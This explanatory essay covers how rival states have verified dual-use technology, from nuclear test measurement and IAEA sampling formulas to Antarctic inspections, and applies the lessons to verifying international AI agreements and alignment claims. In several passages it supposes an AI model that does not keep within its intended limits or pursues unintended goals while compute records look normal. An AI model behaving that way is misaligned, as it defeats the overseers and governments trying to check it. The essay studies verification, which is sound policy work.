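# How Rival States Have Verified Dual-Use Technology, and What It Means for Checking AI Alignment

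## What does it mean for rival states to verify a technology?

On 17 August 1988, the United States set off a nuclear explosion beneath the Nevada desert while Soviet scientists measured its force with their own instruments. Forty-five Soviet personnel had come to the test site, and cables connected their equipment to the nuclear device 2,020 feet underground. Signs by the fence around the cables read "Deadly Force Authorized", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

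The two governments called this the Joint Verification Experiment. According to an official American statement from that day (Reagan Library, 1988), its purpose was to agree on ways of checking compliance with two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions, so that both countries could ratify them. In September, American scientists in return measured a Soviet explosion at the test site near Semipalatinsk.

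Rival states have made verification arrangements for several technologies with both civilian and military uses, including rockets, nuclear reactors and chemical plants. Some of these arrangements kept working through years of hostility, while others collapsed. Researchers now study that record because, if the United States and China ever agreed to limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), each would want to know whether the other was keeping them.

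### The vocabulary

*Dual-use technology* is technology with both civilian and military uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector who finds a fermenter still has to learn what its owner does with it, whereas the purpose of a nuclear warhead is immediately clear.

*Monitoring* means collecting information about what another party is doing. For example, a seismic station monitors a distant test range by recording tremors from it. *Verification* means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether a party is keeping an agreement, as when a government concludes from those tremors that an explosion broke a treaty limit. SIPRI's *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides the process into stages. Instruments gather data, specialists process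 the data into usable form, analysts study the result by the rules of their discipline, and someone decides whether the event was a violation. Evidence from other sources usually comes in at that last stage, because data from a single instrument is rarely enough to decide.

A *declaration* is a state's own report of its relevant facilities, materials, weapons or activities. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, must declare all their facilities connected with chemical weapons, which gives inspectors a list to compare with what they find. A *confidence-building measure* is a step, often voluntary, that reduces suspicion by sharing information but does not prove compliance. The reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention send to the United Nations are an example.

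States can watch one another from a distance with *national technical means*, their own remote monitoring tools, such as satellites and seismic sensors. Some treaties help these tools along. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union each had to uncover missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could confirm what was inside, as UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003) explains. (UNIDIR is the United Nations' disarmament research institute.)

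In an *on-site inspection*, a team visits a site for a limited time to check compliance there. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare the uranium in a fuel plant with the plant's books. Such routine visits imply no suspicion. A *challenge inspection* is one that a party demands because it suspects another of a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections at short notice, at any place, with no right of refusal. UNIDIR distinguishes a green light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if the members vote for it, from a red light rule, under which it goes ahead unless they vote to stop it. A United Nations panel of government experts (2007) found that states use challenge inspections often under some agreements and hardly ever under others.

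*Managed access* is a set of rules that let inspectors answer their question while the host shields unrelated secrets. The host may cover equipment with a shroud or switch off certain computers, and inspectors may be limited to designated areas, perhaps picked at random. Using a shroud to hide evidence that bears on the treaty is a violation. Hosts want these rules because, as SIPRI points out, it is virtually impossible to design a monitoring device that picks up only evidence of compliance. Access that proves compliance can also reveal exploitable secrets, a problem specialists call the transparency-security trade-off.

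### From rule to response

Verification has the same five steps for any technology: a rule, a declaration, a measurement, a judgement and a response. Participants in the Nevada experiment rehearsed most of these steps.

The rule came from the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, the force of about 150,000 tons of TNT. The wording of a rule affects how hard it is to check. A complete ban is almost always easier to check than a limit, because finding one forbidden item proves a violation and nobody has to count the rest. UNIDIR reports that this reasoning encouraged the United States and the Soviet Union to ban all their intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 1987 instead of allowing each side a few.

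For the declaration, each government gave the other the size, location and geology of five of its past explosions in June 1988, and rock cores from its test areas. Each side could then calibrate its instruments using the other's stated explosion sizes.

Soviet and American officials disagreed about how to measure the yield of a nuclear test. The Soviets favoured seismometers, which can record an explosion's tremors from thousands of miles away. A formula then converts the tremors into an estimate of yield. The Americans favoured a system called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole a few yards from the device, and the blast destroys the cable from the bottom up. The rate at which the cable shortens shows how fast the shock wave is moving, and a formula converts that speed into a yield. The American government held that seismometers could be wrong by as much as 100%. CORRTEX was more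 accurate, but it brought foreign technicians within yards of a nuclear device at a secret site.

An international body may do the checking, but the United Nations panel left the states that are party to an agreement ultimately responsible for assessing compliance, and they do not decide on technical grounds alone. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to support a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much remaining uncertainty a government would accept, and Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks.

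A response can be anything from a request for clarification to sanctions or force authorized by the United Nations Security Council. Without the prospect of a response, the earlier steps are much less useful, because a government has little reason to fear being caught.

Some arrangements rely more on some of the five steps than on others. According to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), some agreements between Washington and Moscow relied on satellites, and presumably spies, with no system of declarations and inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has a rule and a channel for complaints but no formal inspection process.

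### False alarms, missed violations and time

A verifier can raise a false alarm about a party that is keeping the agreement, or miss a real violation. Both have happened in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union each wrongly challenged the other over suspected breaches of the 150-kiloton limit. The IAEA's earlier inspection system concentrated on the sites that states declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Baker notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite that system.

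A government needs better evidence to reduce both false accusations and missed violations. With the same instruments, reducing one error increases the other. Suppose seismometers can show double an explosion's true yield, so that a lawful test of 100 kilotons might appear as 200. If the United States protests every reading above 150 kilotons, it will sometimes accuse the Soviet Union falsely. If it protests only readings above 300, it will miss a 250-kiloton violation even when its instruments measure the yield correctly.

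The IAEA openly sets a numerical tolerance for missed violations. Its safeguards glossary gives a formula for how many containers of nuclear material inspectors should check in a store: *n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up. *N* is the number of containers, *D* is the number a cheat would have to tamper with to collect enough material to cause concern, and *β* is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. If a store has 100 equal containers and a cheat would need to tamper with 10, inspectors must check 21 to limit the chance of missing it to 10%, but only 7 if they accept a 50% chance. The formula assumes that measurement error is negligible, so real inspections need more care.

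Verification therefore cannot provide certainty, but it can be useful without it. UNIDIR lists deterrence as one of three aims of verification, along with detection and confidence-building, and even a moderate chance of exposure can deter a government because it cannot count on escaping detection. American officials during the Cold War nonetheless wanted systems that gave unambiguous evidence. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) used a simple model to argue that this was the wrong test, because a system can give more ambiguous evidence and still be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms.

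Timing matters as much as accuracy. UNIDIR's practical standard is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act. The other parties need that time to press the violator back into compliance, or to prepare their own defences if pressure fails. The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on an estimate of how quickly a state could turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming all the necessary facilities are ready. The estimate is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors must therefore check a store of plutonium metal much more often than a store of low-enriched fuel.

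Daley applies the same reasoning to AI. An alarm that comes after a state has trained a forbidden model and copied it "provides information, not a warning". If a missile is discovered late, its owner can still dismantle it under supervision, but a model discovered late may already have copies that nobody can trace.

### Two families of verification

Nuclear verification has two main branches, which Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay with James McKeon, separates by who checks whom.

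In one form of verification, an international agency checks that civilian programmes stay civilian, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. States may keep their reactors and build more, while the agency checks whether they have diverted enough nuclear material to make a weapon. It inspects trusted and distrusted members alike. This is expensive when only a tiny minority might ever cheat, but equal treatment makes it easier for governments to accept inspectors without admitting wrongdoing.

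In the other family, rivals check limits on each other's arms. The weapons may be lawful up to an agreed number, so the evidence often lies among military secrets, and each side can expect only as much access as it grants. Methods vary widely. FAS's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* recounts how American inspectors patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter of a Soviet missile plant in 1988, whereas a worldwide network of sensors monitors for nuclear tests without anyone entering a test site. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two families because its inspectors visit civilian chemical plants and also oversee the destruction of weapons stocks.

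Panda complains that writers on AI borrow from both branches without distinguishing them. An AI agreement between the United States and China would combine the two. The parties would be suspicious rivals checking each other, as in the missile treaties. But much of what they checked would be *compute*, the chips and processing used to train and run AI models, and a single data centre may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programmes at once. These facilities would be at least as entangled with civilian life as the ones the IAEA inspects.

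### Counting a thing and judging it safe

Inspectors in both families have nearly always tried to establish where something was, how much of it there was, or that it was absent. An American officer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities* described the first Soviet inspections under the 1987 missile treaty as "basically to count and record". Some of these tasks are hard. To show that a country has no secret enrichment plant, inspectors must consider its whole territory, not only the listed sites. Still, each task concerns a physical claim that is already true or false, and inspectors with enough access could in principle determine which, within a known margin of error.

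Few inspectors have had to decide whether a technology was safe. International reviews of nuclear reactors come closest to an exception. The Soviet officers who counted American missiles did not need to know whether one might explode by accident. Judging safety partly means predicting how a technology will behave in conditions that may not have arisen yet, and inspectors cannot do that by counting what is there on the day they visit.

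The comparison with AI depends on this difference. An *alignment claim* is a developer's or state's claim that an AI model pursues intended goals and stays within intended limits, in both tested and untested situations. It is therefore a claim about safety, and an exact record of how many chips a developer used, for how long and in which building does not establish it.

The AI agreements that now look most practical concern quantities. Daley's test case would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Daley concedes that this would track a warning indicator rather than capability itself. Such a system would be even less informative about alignment, because two training runs of the same size, on the same chips, could leave similar compute records but produce one model that keeps within its limits and another that does not.

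Nuclear inspectors have also been able to avoid questions about purpose. When the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could acquire material for a bomb, it considers what is technically plausible and does not judge whether the state intends to try. Inspectors checking an alignment claim could not avoid such questions, because the claim is about the model's goals. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) records that more than 20 nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged risks from unintentional misalignment at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. But governments have no agreed unit for measuring misalignment, as they have kilotons for explosions and kilograms for plutonium.

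## Why do rivals so rarely accept inspection?

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements signed since 1713. They are only somewhat more common than wars between states, and some rely on self-reporting alone. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2% of global output.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes states' refusal of inspection to a transparency-security trade-off. The usual explanation is that each government fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete because it doesn't explain why states refuse inspection. A state that wants to prove it is keeping a limit can let its rival inspect. With enough access, the rival would catch any cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other.

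### A floor and a ceiling on access

The model has an arming state, which might build a new weapon, and a monitoring state, which wants to stop it. The monitoring state can respond to arming with an attack, sanctions or weapons of its own, all of which do damage or use up resources. A deal would let both sides avoid this. The arming state would not build the weapon, and in return the monitoring state would offer it better terms in whatever they are disputing. The monitoring state would withdraw those terms if it detected cheating.

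The deal needs a minimum level of monitoring, because the arming state complies only if it expects to lose more from cheating than it gains. Suppose a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success, and monitors catch half of the attempts that fail. Success also ends the deal, because the new weapon becomes known. A state that cheats then loses the deal 55% of the time (10% plus half of the remaining 90%). If the deal is worth 10 units to the state and the expected gain from the attempt is 7, the expected loss is 5.5 units, so it cheats. To deter it, monitors would have to catch more than two-thirds of failed attempts.

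The minimum monitoring a deal needs rises when a state could build the weapon quickly or when the weapon would shift the balance of power sharply. A ban on nuclear weapons therefore needs closer monitoring than a limit of 100 weapons, since a few hidden bombs matter more when the other side has none. Sometimes satellites and spies can provide enough monitoring by themselves, and the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which the arming state admits inspectors or reports information.

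There is also a limit to how much access a state can safely allow. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may learn how to attack it. The more they learn, the better the monitoring state would do in a war, until it would gain more by breaking the deal and using the information than by keeping it. The arming state foresees this and refuses to allow that much access. If it could safely allow only enough access for monitors to catch half of its failed attempts to arm, but deterrence required catching two-thirds, no level of access would satisfy both governments and there would be no deal.

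The model implies that if inspections revealed only compliance, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the two sides could keep adding access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. Coe and Vaynman therefore treat the trade-off, rather than the fear of cheating alone, as the main obstacle. The model assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, but Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of false alarms to make deals harder to sustain without changing the basic result.

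### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three very different rivalries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting his life. To confirm that the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to enter his palaces and question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons work and also guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

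The tapes are strong evidence because the speakers did not expect outsiders to hear them. It is less certain that Iraq would have accepted full inspection if its leader had been safe. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to oppose permanent monitoring.

Between the world wars, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a country could quickly turn conscripts into soldiers and civilian aircraft into bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused because it feared inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised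 to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared exposure partly because France might stop believing the promise.

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection of land and air forces could have worked, because Allied inspectors had already policed German disarmament after 1919. The evidence is mixed. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites a historian who found that those inspectors struggled to tell military from civilian machinery, and that one firm made artillery under cover of railway work.

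Coe and Vaynman compare failed Cold War talks with later successes on similar weapons. In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the number of missiles and bombers, with extensive on-site inspection. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and Coe and Vaynman quote evidence that American officials privately disliked them just as much. The SALT I agreement of 1972 required no inspections. Satellites could by then count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles.

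The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because the missiles were carried on mobile launchers. Washington first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same right in America. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The two sides agreed only after designing narrower inspections.

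These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others, and Vaynman and Volpe trace the difference to two properties. The first, *distinguishability*, is how easily military uses of a technology can be told from civilian ones. This depends on how the military version looks, how engineers develop it, how armed forces deploy it, and how fast someone could convert a civilian version to military use. When the uses are hard to tell apart, a rival must look more closely to detect a violation.

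*Integration* is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. When integration is high, an inspector checking one weapon is likely to learn about many other things. Nuclear technology is less integrated because it has few uses and is usually kept apart from other military activity. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal nuclear industrial secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign that the officials feared exposing the rest of their defences.

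Combining the two properties gives four groups, shown here with one example each and the number of cases in the study.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | Long-range missiles since 1970: rivals can tell them from space rockets, and inspection exposes little else (2 cases) | Warships: inspection would expose a lot, but rivals can count ships without it (16 cases) |
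| **Low distinguishability** | Production of nuclear material: rivals need inspection, and hosts can tolerate it (6 cases) | Cyber weapons: rivals need inspection, and hosts cannot tolerate it (5 cases) |

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used to arm themselves since the industrial revolution. Their list has 24 technologies but 29 episodes, because five technologies changed group over time. They left out components and production methods, such as semiconductors and industrial machinery. Most of these would have fallen in the bottom-right group with cyber weapons. States have hardly tried to limit the omitted technologies, so including them would have overstated the support for the theory.

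The bottom-right group contains five cases: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, and space technology since 1970, which includes the failed talks on anti-satellite weapons. Vaynman and Volpe found one agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. They expect AI to belong in this group too. Both cases in the top-left group produced agreements.

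Results in the other two groups were more varied. States agreed to limit early biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear technology, but not early long-range rockets. For technologies like warships, they often either relied on intelligence alone or restricted where inspectors could go. Under the Korean armistice, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

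Vaynman and Volpe code five of the 29 episodes as neutral, meaning they neither support nor contradict the theory. States had other reasons to avoid limits on early firearms and hypersonic vehicles. The limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries, which had little choice about inspection.

The poor record of the bottom-right group is the most informative result, but it rests on only five cases. The predictions for the two mixed groups are easier to satisfy. For warships and similar technologies, an agreement with either no inspection or limited inspection supports the theory. For early rockets, the failure to agree also counts as consistent with it. Researchers rated each technology high or low qualitatively, weighing its attributes case by case, so another team might have placed some borderline technologies differently.

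### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 test-ban dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year shows both the strength and the limits of the trade-off argument. Some inspection seemed necessary because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union had long objected that compulsory inspections would let foreigners collect information unrelated to testing. Coe and Vaynman report that, according to a secret paper written that year for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, access to Soviet territory might indeed reveal targets for an attack on Soviet forces. The paper added that Soviet leaders also disliked having any authority on their soil that they did not control.

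This explains why Moscow wanted few inspections, but not why the two governments could not agree on a number between three and seven. Moscow had already agreed to admit some foreign inspectors, and Washington had accepted that it would not visit the site of every suspicious tremor. The number was not the only obstacle, since Daley notes that the governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language.

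Another explanation, from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which Daley summarises, is that what counts as "adequate" verification is partly a political choice. Much of the argument in the test-ban debate concerned cavity decoupling, in which a country muffles the tremors from a bomb by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but nobody knew how easily a cheat could find or dig a suitable cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other traces. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and argued that any remaining chance of evasion ruled a treaty out. Supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for adequate verification followed from the science.

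Coe and Vaynman respond to explanations based on domestic politics by arguing that hawks and doves disagree mainly about how likely and how dangerous cheating would be. If inspection revealed no secrets, governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring the hawks wanted. This argument works for hawks who would be satisfied by some level of monitoring, but not for opponents who treat every conceivable evasion as disqualifying, because no inspection system can rule out every evasion.

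### Interest, parity and leaders

Both theories assume that rivals would gain from a deal. Vaynman and Volpe hold political factors constant to isolate the effect of technology, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a deal always saves money because arming is costly. A government that expects to win an arms race may not think a deal would benefit it. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a government that believes in superiority should prefer to get it through negotiation, which costs less, but the weaker side would then have to give up its chance to catch up.

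That problem arose in 1964, when the Soviet Union opposed the proposed freeze partly because it had fewer weapons and the freeze would have kept it behind. By the time of SALT I the two sides were roughly equal, so parity could explain SALT I's success as well as satellites do. Vaynman and Volpe give a third explanation, which is that by the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its military missiles in silos and launching its space rockets from well-known sites, so American analysts could tell them apart. They say this had little to do with better satellites, although Vaynman had credited satellites in earlier work with Coe. All three changes happened within a few years, so comparing the two negotiations cannot separate their effects.

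The trade-off also depends on what leaders believe they need to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the Soviet General Staff objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The political leaders outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the military without much changing the balance of power. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) cites this shift in Soviet thinking as evidence that a government's view of the secrecy it needs can change. The paper also questions whether arms control requires parity, and urges the United States to consider deals with unequal terms.

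*Enemies in Agreement* explains inspection agreements mainly through domestic politics. Vaynman argues that new leaders or public unrest make a rival harder to predict, and that this uncertainty can help negotiations. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat will not seek a deal. If a change of leadership lowers that to nearer 50%, a deal becomes worth the risk, provided it includes intensive inspection. States that already cooperate informally hedge against the same kind of uncertainty by putting their understanding in writing and adding light monitoring.

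Her main example of the first path is the 1987 missile treaty. That September, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty three months later.

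## Why did Antarctica get open inspection and outer space almost none?

The Antarctic Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed in 1959, lets inspectors enter any station on the continent at any time, with no limit on the number of inspections. Four years later, the two governments could not agree on whether a test ban should allow three inspections a year or seven. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons from orbit but gave nobody the right to look inside a satellite.

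Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had much to hide in Antarctica. Both already had spy satellites in orbit, however, and American officials believed they could detect a breach of the space treaty without inspectors. These conditions, both of which have since changed, explain most of the difference between the two treaties.

### What the Antarctic Treaty opens

The twelve original signatories of the Antarctic Treaty wanted to keep Argentina, Chile and Britain from fighting over their overlapping territorial claims. *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*, written by the former American diplomat William Muntean for CSIS, a Washington think tank, says the countries nearest the continent also feared that someone would use it as a staging ground for military forces, a nuclear test site or a dump for nuclear waste. Article I of the treaty therefore reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes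 and forbids military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Article V forbids nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Soldiers may still work there in support of science.

Under Article VII, any consultative party, meaning a member that does substantial research in Antarctica and so has a say in decisions, may appoint inspectors. In 2026, 29 of the treaty's 58 members were consultative parties. Their inspectors may visit all stations, installations and equipment, as well as ships and aircraft where they load or unload. Parties may also observe from the air. An inspection requires no vote or alleged violation, and the host cannot refuse it.

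The article also requires each member to give the others advance notice of its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel or equipment it intends to bring.

American negotiators insisted that each country should be able to inspect alone, because they remembered how hard it had been to run multinational inspections during the Korean War. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, also told the Senate that Antarctica would provide practical experience of inspection. Washington hoped to use that experience in later agreements on nuclear testing, surprise attack and disarmament, which Moscow was resisting at the time.

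Coe and Vaynman's trade-off probably explains why Moscow accepted inspectors in Antarctica when it objected to them almost everywhere else. An inspector at a Soviet polar station would learn almost nothing about how to attack the Soviet Union, and the continent had no factories, garrisons or missile sites to see on the way.

### Sixty years of visits

New Zealand carried out the first inspection in 1963, visiting two stations that belonged to its ally, the United States. The United States followed in 1964 with a tour that included two Soviet stations. Secretary of State Dean Rusk reminded the team that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative there. The United States then published the findings. Because the first inspection was between allies and the results were public, a visit to a rival looked routine rather than accusatory.

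CSIS counts 60 inspections between 1961 and February 2020. The table covers five countries and uses CSIS figures for four of them. Australia's total comes from the Australian Antarctic Program, the government agency that runs the country's stations, and goes up to December 2023.

| Country | Inspections | Where and when |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | Includes eight of the 13 that all countries carried out before 1985 |
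| Australia | 12 | East Antarctica, the Ross Sea and the Antarctic Peninsula |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 138 sites, more than any other country; only two inspections outside its own claim |
| China | 2 | 1990 and 2015 |
| Russia | 2 | Both in 2012, jointly with the United States |

The totals depend on how one counts. *The United States Staying the Course in Antarctica* (Muntean, 2026) calls the American inspection of January 2026 the 16th, although Muntean's earlier article had already given a total of 17.

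Inspection coverage is uneven. No inspector visited Russia's Molodezhnaya station between 1983 and 2020, though Australians observed it from the air in 2010. France's Dumont d'Urville station had no inspection between 1995 and 2023. The Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017) listed more than 30 facilities that nobody had inspected since 1998. Some had never been inspected, including China's Kunlun station and Russia's Progress station, which had operated since 1989.

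Distance and expense account for most of these gaps, as Press and McGee explain in *Transparency and the Importance of Mutual Assurance in the Antarctic Treaty System* (2026). To reach Molodezhnaya in 2020, an Australian team flew about 700 kilometres beyond Australia's Mawson station, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Australia conducts Antarctic Treaty inspections*. France told the 2017 review that the main cost was logistics rather than air fares. The US Congress set aside at least $118 million for American Antarctic logistics in 2026, though that money supports the whole research programme and not inspections in particular.

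The conditions also reduce surprise. Arriving unannounced at an isolated station can be dangerous, so most hosts get some warning. South Africa pointed out in 2017 that poor communications may prevent inspectors from telling a station when they will arrive. Britain was willing to have its inspectors follow a host's safety rules only if those rules did not restrict where they could go. Inspectors have an unlimited legal right of access, but a team that needs a cleared runway, a radio reply or a lift across the ice still depends partly on its host.

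### The American inspections of 2020 and 2026

In early 2020 a US team led by Muntean inspected the Chinese building site on Inexpressible Island, in the Ross Sea, that later became Qinling station. The United States had sent other governments the inspectors' names in December but not their destinations, and it told the three stations on the route about 36 hours before the team reached the first one. It also did not tell New Zealand, which claims the area, where the team was going. This showed that a territorial claim gives no control over inspections.

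The inspectors saw every part of each station. They found no weapons, military equipment or explosives, and reported no violation. Italy and South Korea had military personnel at their stations, as the treaty permits. AccuWeather, a weather and news service, reports that the team found no military support staff at the Chinese site. The team's main concern was that staff at the large American station at McMurdo might have to rescue people from the newer stations nearby, so in its report it encouraged the Chinese to communicate more with their Italian and South Korean neighbours.

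This is good evidence about the site in 2020, but China did not open the station until 2024. CSIS's *China Makes Progress on Its Fifth Antarctic Research Station* describes plans for satellite antennas there that could serve research, military forces or intelligence agencies. Inspectors visiting the half-built station could not check how China would use equipment it had not yet installed.

In January 2026 American officials made an unannounced visit to Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations in the Larsemann Hills of East Antarctica. CSIS's *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?* notes that these stations are close together. One trip could therefore cover an ally and two rivals, and no country could complain of being singled out. The State Department said the inspection reflected its commitment to enforcing the treaty's rules,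 including those on military activity and mining.

Relations among the members were poor by then. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, some governments condemned Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine at treaty meetings, and delegates walked out when Russia replied. Yet the parties welcomed the American inspection report at their annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026. The host's communiqué, included in the Japanese Environment Ministry's summary of the meeting, *第48回南極条約協議国会議（ATCM48）の結果概要について* (2026), records this and mentions no objection from Russia or China.

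### What a visit cannot settle

Equipment is hardest to judge when scientists and soldiers use it in the same way. The Soufan Center (2026), an American security research group, cites a report that four Chinese stations can serve as reference stations for BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. A receiver at a reference station compares its precisely known position with the one the satellites give, and engineers use the difference to correct the system's errors. Glaciologists need accurate positions to measure how ice moves, and armed forces need them to guide weapons. An inspector can photograph the receiver and confirm that it works as described, but cannot see who uses the corrections thousands of miles away.

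Analysts disagree about how much this matters. The Soufan Center also cites CSIS's suggestion that Qinling could collect signals from Australia and New Zealand, and data from rockets launched there. According to the Lowy Institute, the researcher Claire Young replies that Qinling is too far away to do this well, and that China could listen more easily from neighbouring states or from its artificial islands in the South China Sea. Strategic Analysis Australia's *Why we should pay attention to China's Antarctic moves* adds that China has built more ground stations in South America and Africa, so its Antarctic ones are becoming less important. By contrast, *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, describes Chinese research facilities as important in Beijing's rivalry with Washington in space.

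If Young is right, misuse of the antennas matters less, but it is no easier to detect. Muntean proposes that governments list their telescopes, cables and satellite equipment, and that inspectors compare the lists with what is on the ground. This would show what equipment each station has, but not whether it is used only for peaceful purposes, as Article I requires.

Even the existing declarations are incomplete. Only 10 of the 29 consultative parties filed an annual report in every one of the ten years before the 2023 meeting, and China filed none between 2017 and 2022. Almost no government reports its military personnel and equipment, although the treaty requires it. Inspectors study these reports before they travel, so a missing report leaves them less to compare with what they find.

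Inspection has also moved towards environmental matters. A protocol signed in 1991 and in force since 1998 added environmental compliance to the inspectors' work. In the 2017 review, governments said a good team needed experts on pollution, fuel tanks, sewage, heritage, safety and law. The resulting list included no specialist in weapons or electronics. Australia argued for concentrating on large facilities, where the environmental risk was greater. American practice varies. The 2020 team included national security experts from the State Department and the Coast Guard, but another American inspection in the previous few years had none.

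The change of emphasis helps preserve the habit of access, because a host that admits someone to check its waste water has to open many of the same doors it would open to someone looking for weapons. But inspectors can miss what they aren't trained to recognise. Their recommendations also aren't binding, and Argentina stressed in 2017 that a report gives only the opinion of the country that wrote it.

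In 2025 the Netherlands, Australia and South Korea asked the treaty's members to become more open, and the members added transparency to their future work plans. The Hiroshima meeting then adopted a resolution urging governments to "redouble efforts" to use the shared reporting system. Press and McGee go further, proposing more access for journalists and civil society and wider use of aerial inspection, which would help countries without large fleets. *The Ice Curtain* (2025), published by the South African news outlet Daily Maverick, accused the governments of ignoring their own transparency rule by shutting the public out of their meetings. Defenders of closed meetings say delegates negotiate more frankly in private. For verification, the missing reports matter more than the closed meetings, because rival governments already attend the meetings but cannot check declarations that were never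 filed.

### A ban in orbit without inspectors

The diplomats who wrote the Outer Space Treaty borrowed selectively from the Antarctic Treaty. Article IV allows states to use the Moon and other celestial bodies only for peaceful purposes and, as in Antarctica, bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. The rule for orbit around the Earth is much narrower and bans only placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction there. Spy satellites and conventional weapons remain lawful in orbit, as do nuclear missiles that only pass through space on the way to a target.

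Article XII allows visits only on the Moon and other celestial bodies. Stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles there are open to representatives of other parties "on a basis of reciprocity", so a state that refuses visitors cannot expect access to other states' facilities. Visitors must give reasonable advance notice so that the host can take safety precautions. No government has built a station on the Moon, and nobody has carried out an inspection under the article.

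Press and McGee credit the Antarctic system with preparing the way for inspection in the Outer Space Treaty. That is true of the Moon, where there was almost nothing to inspect in 1967, but the negotiators provided for no inspection in orbit, where the United States and the Soviet Union were already operating military satellites.

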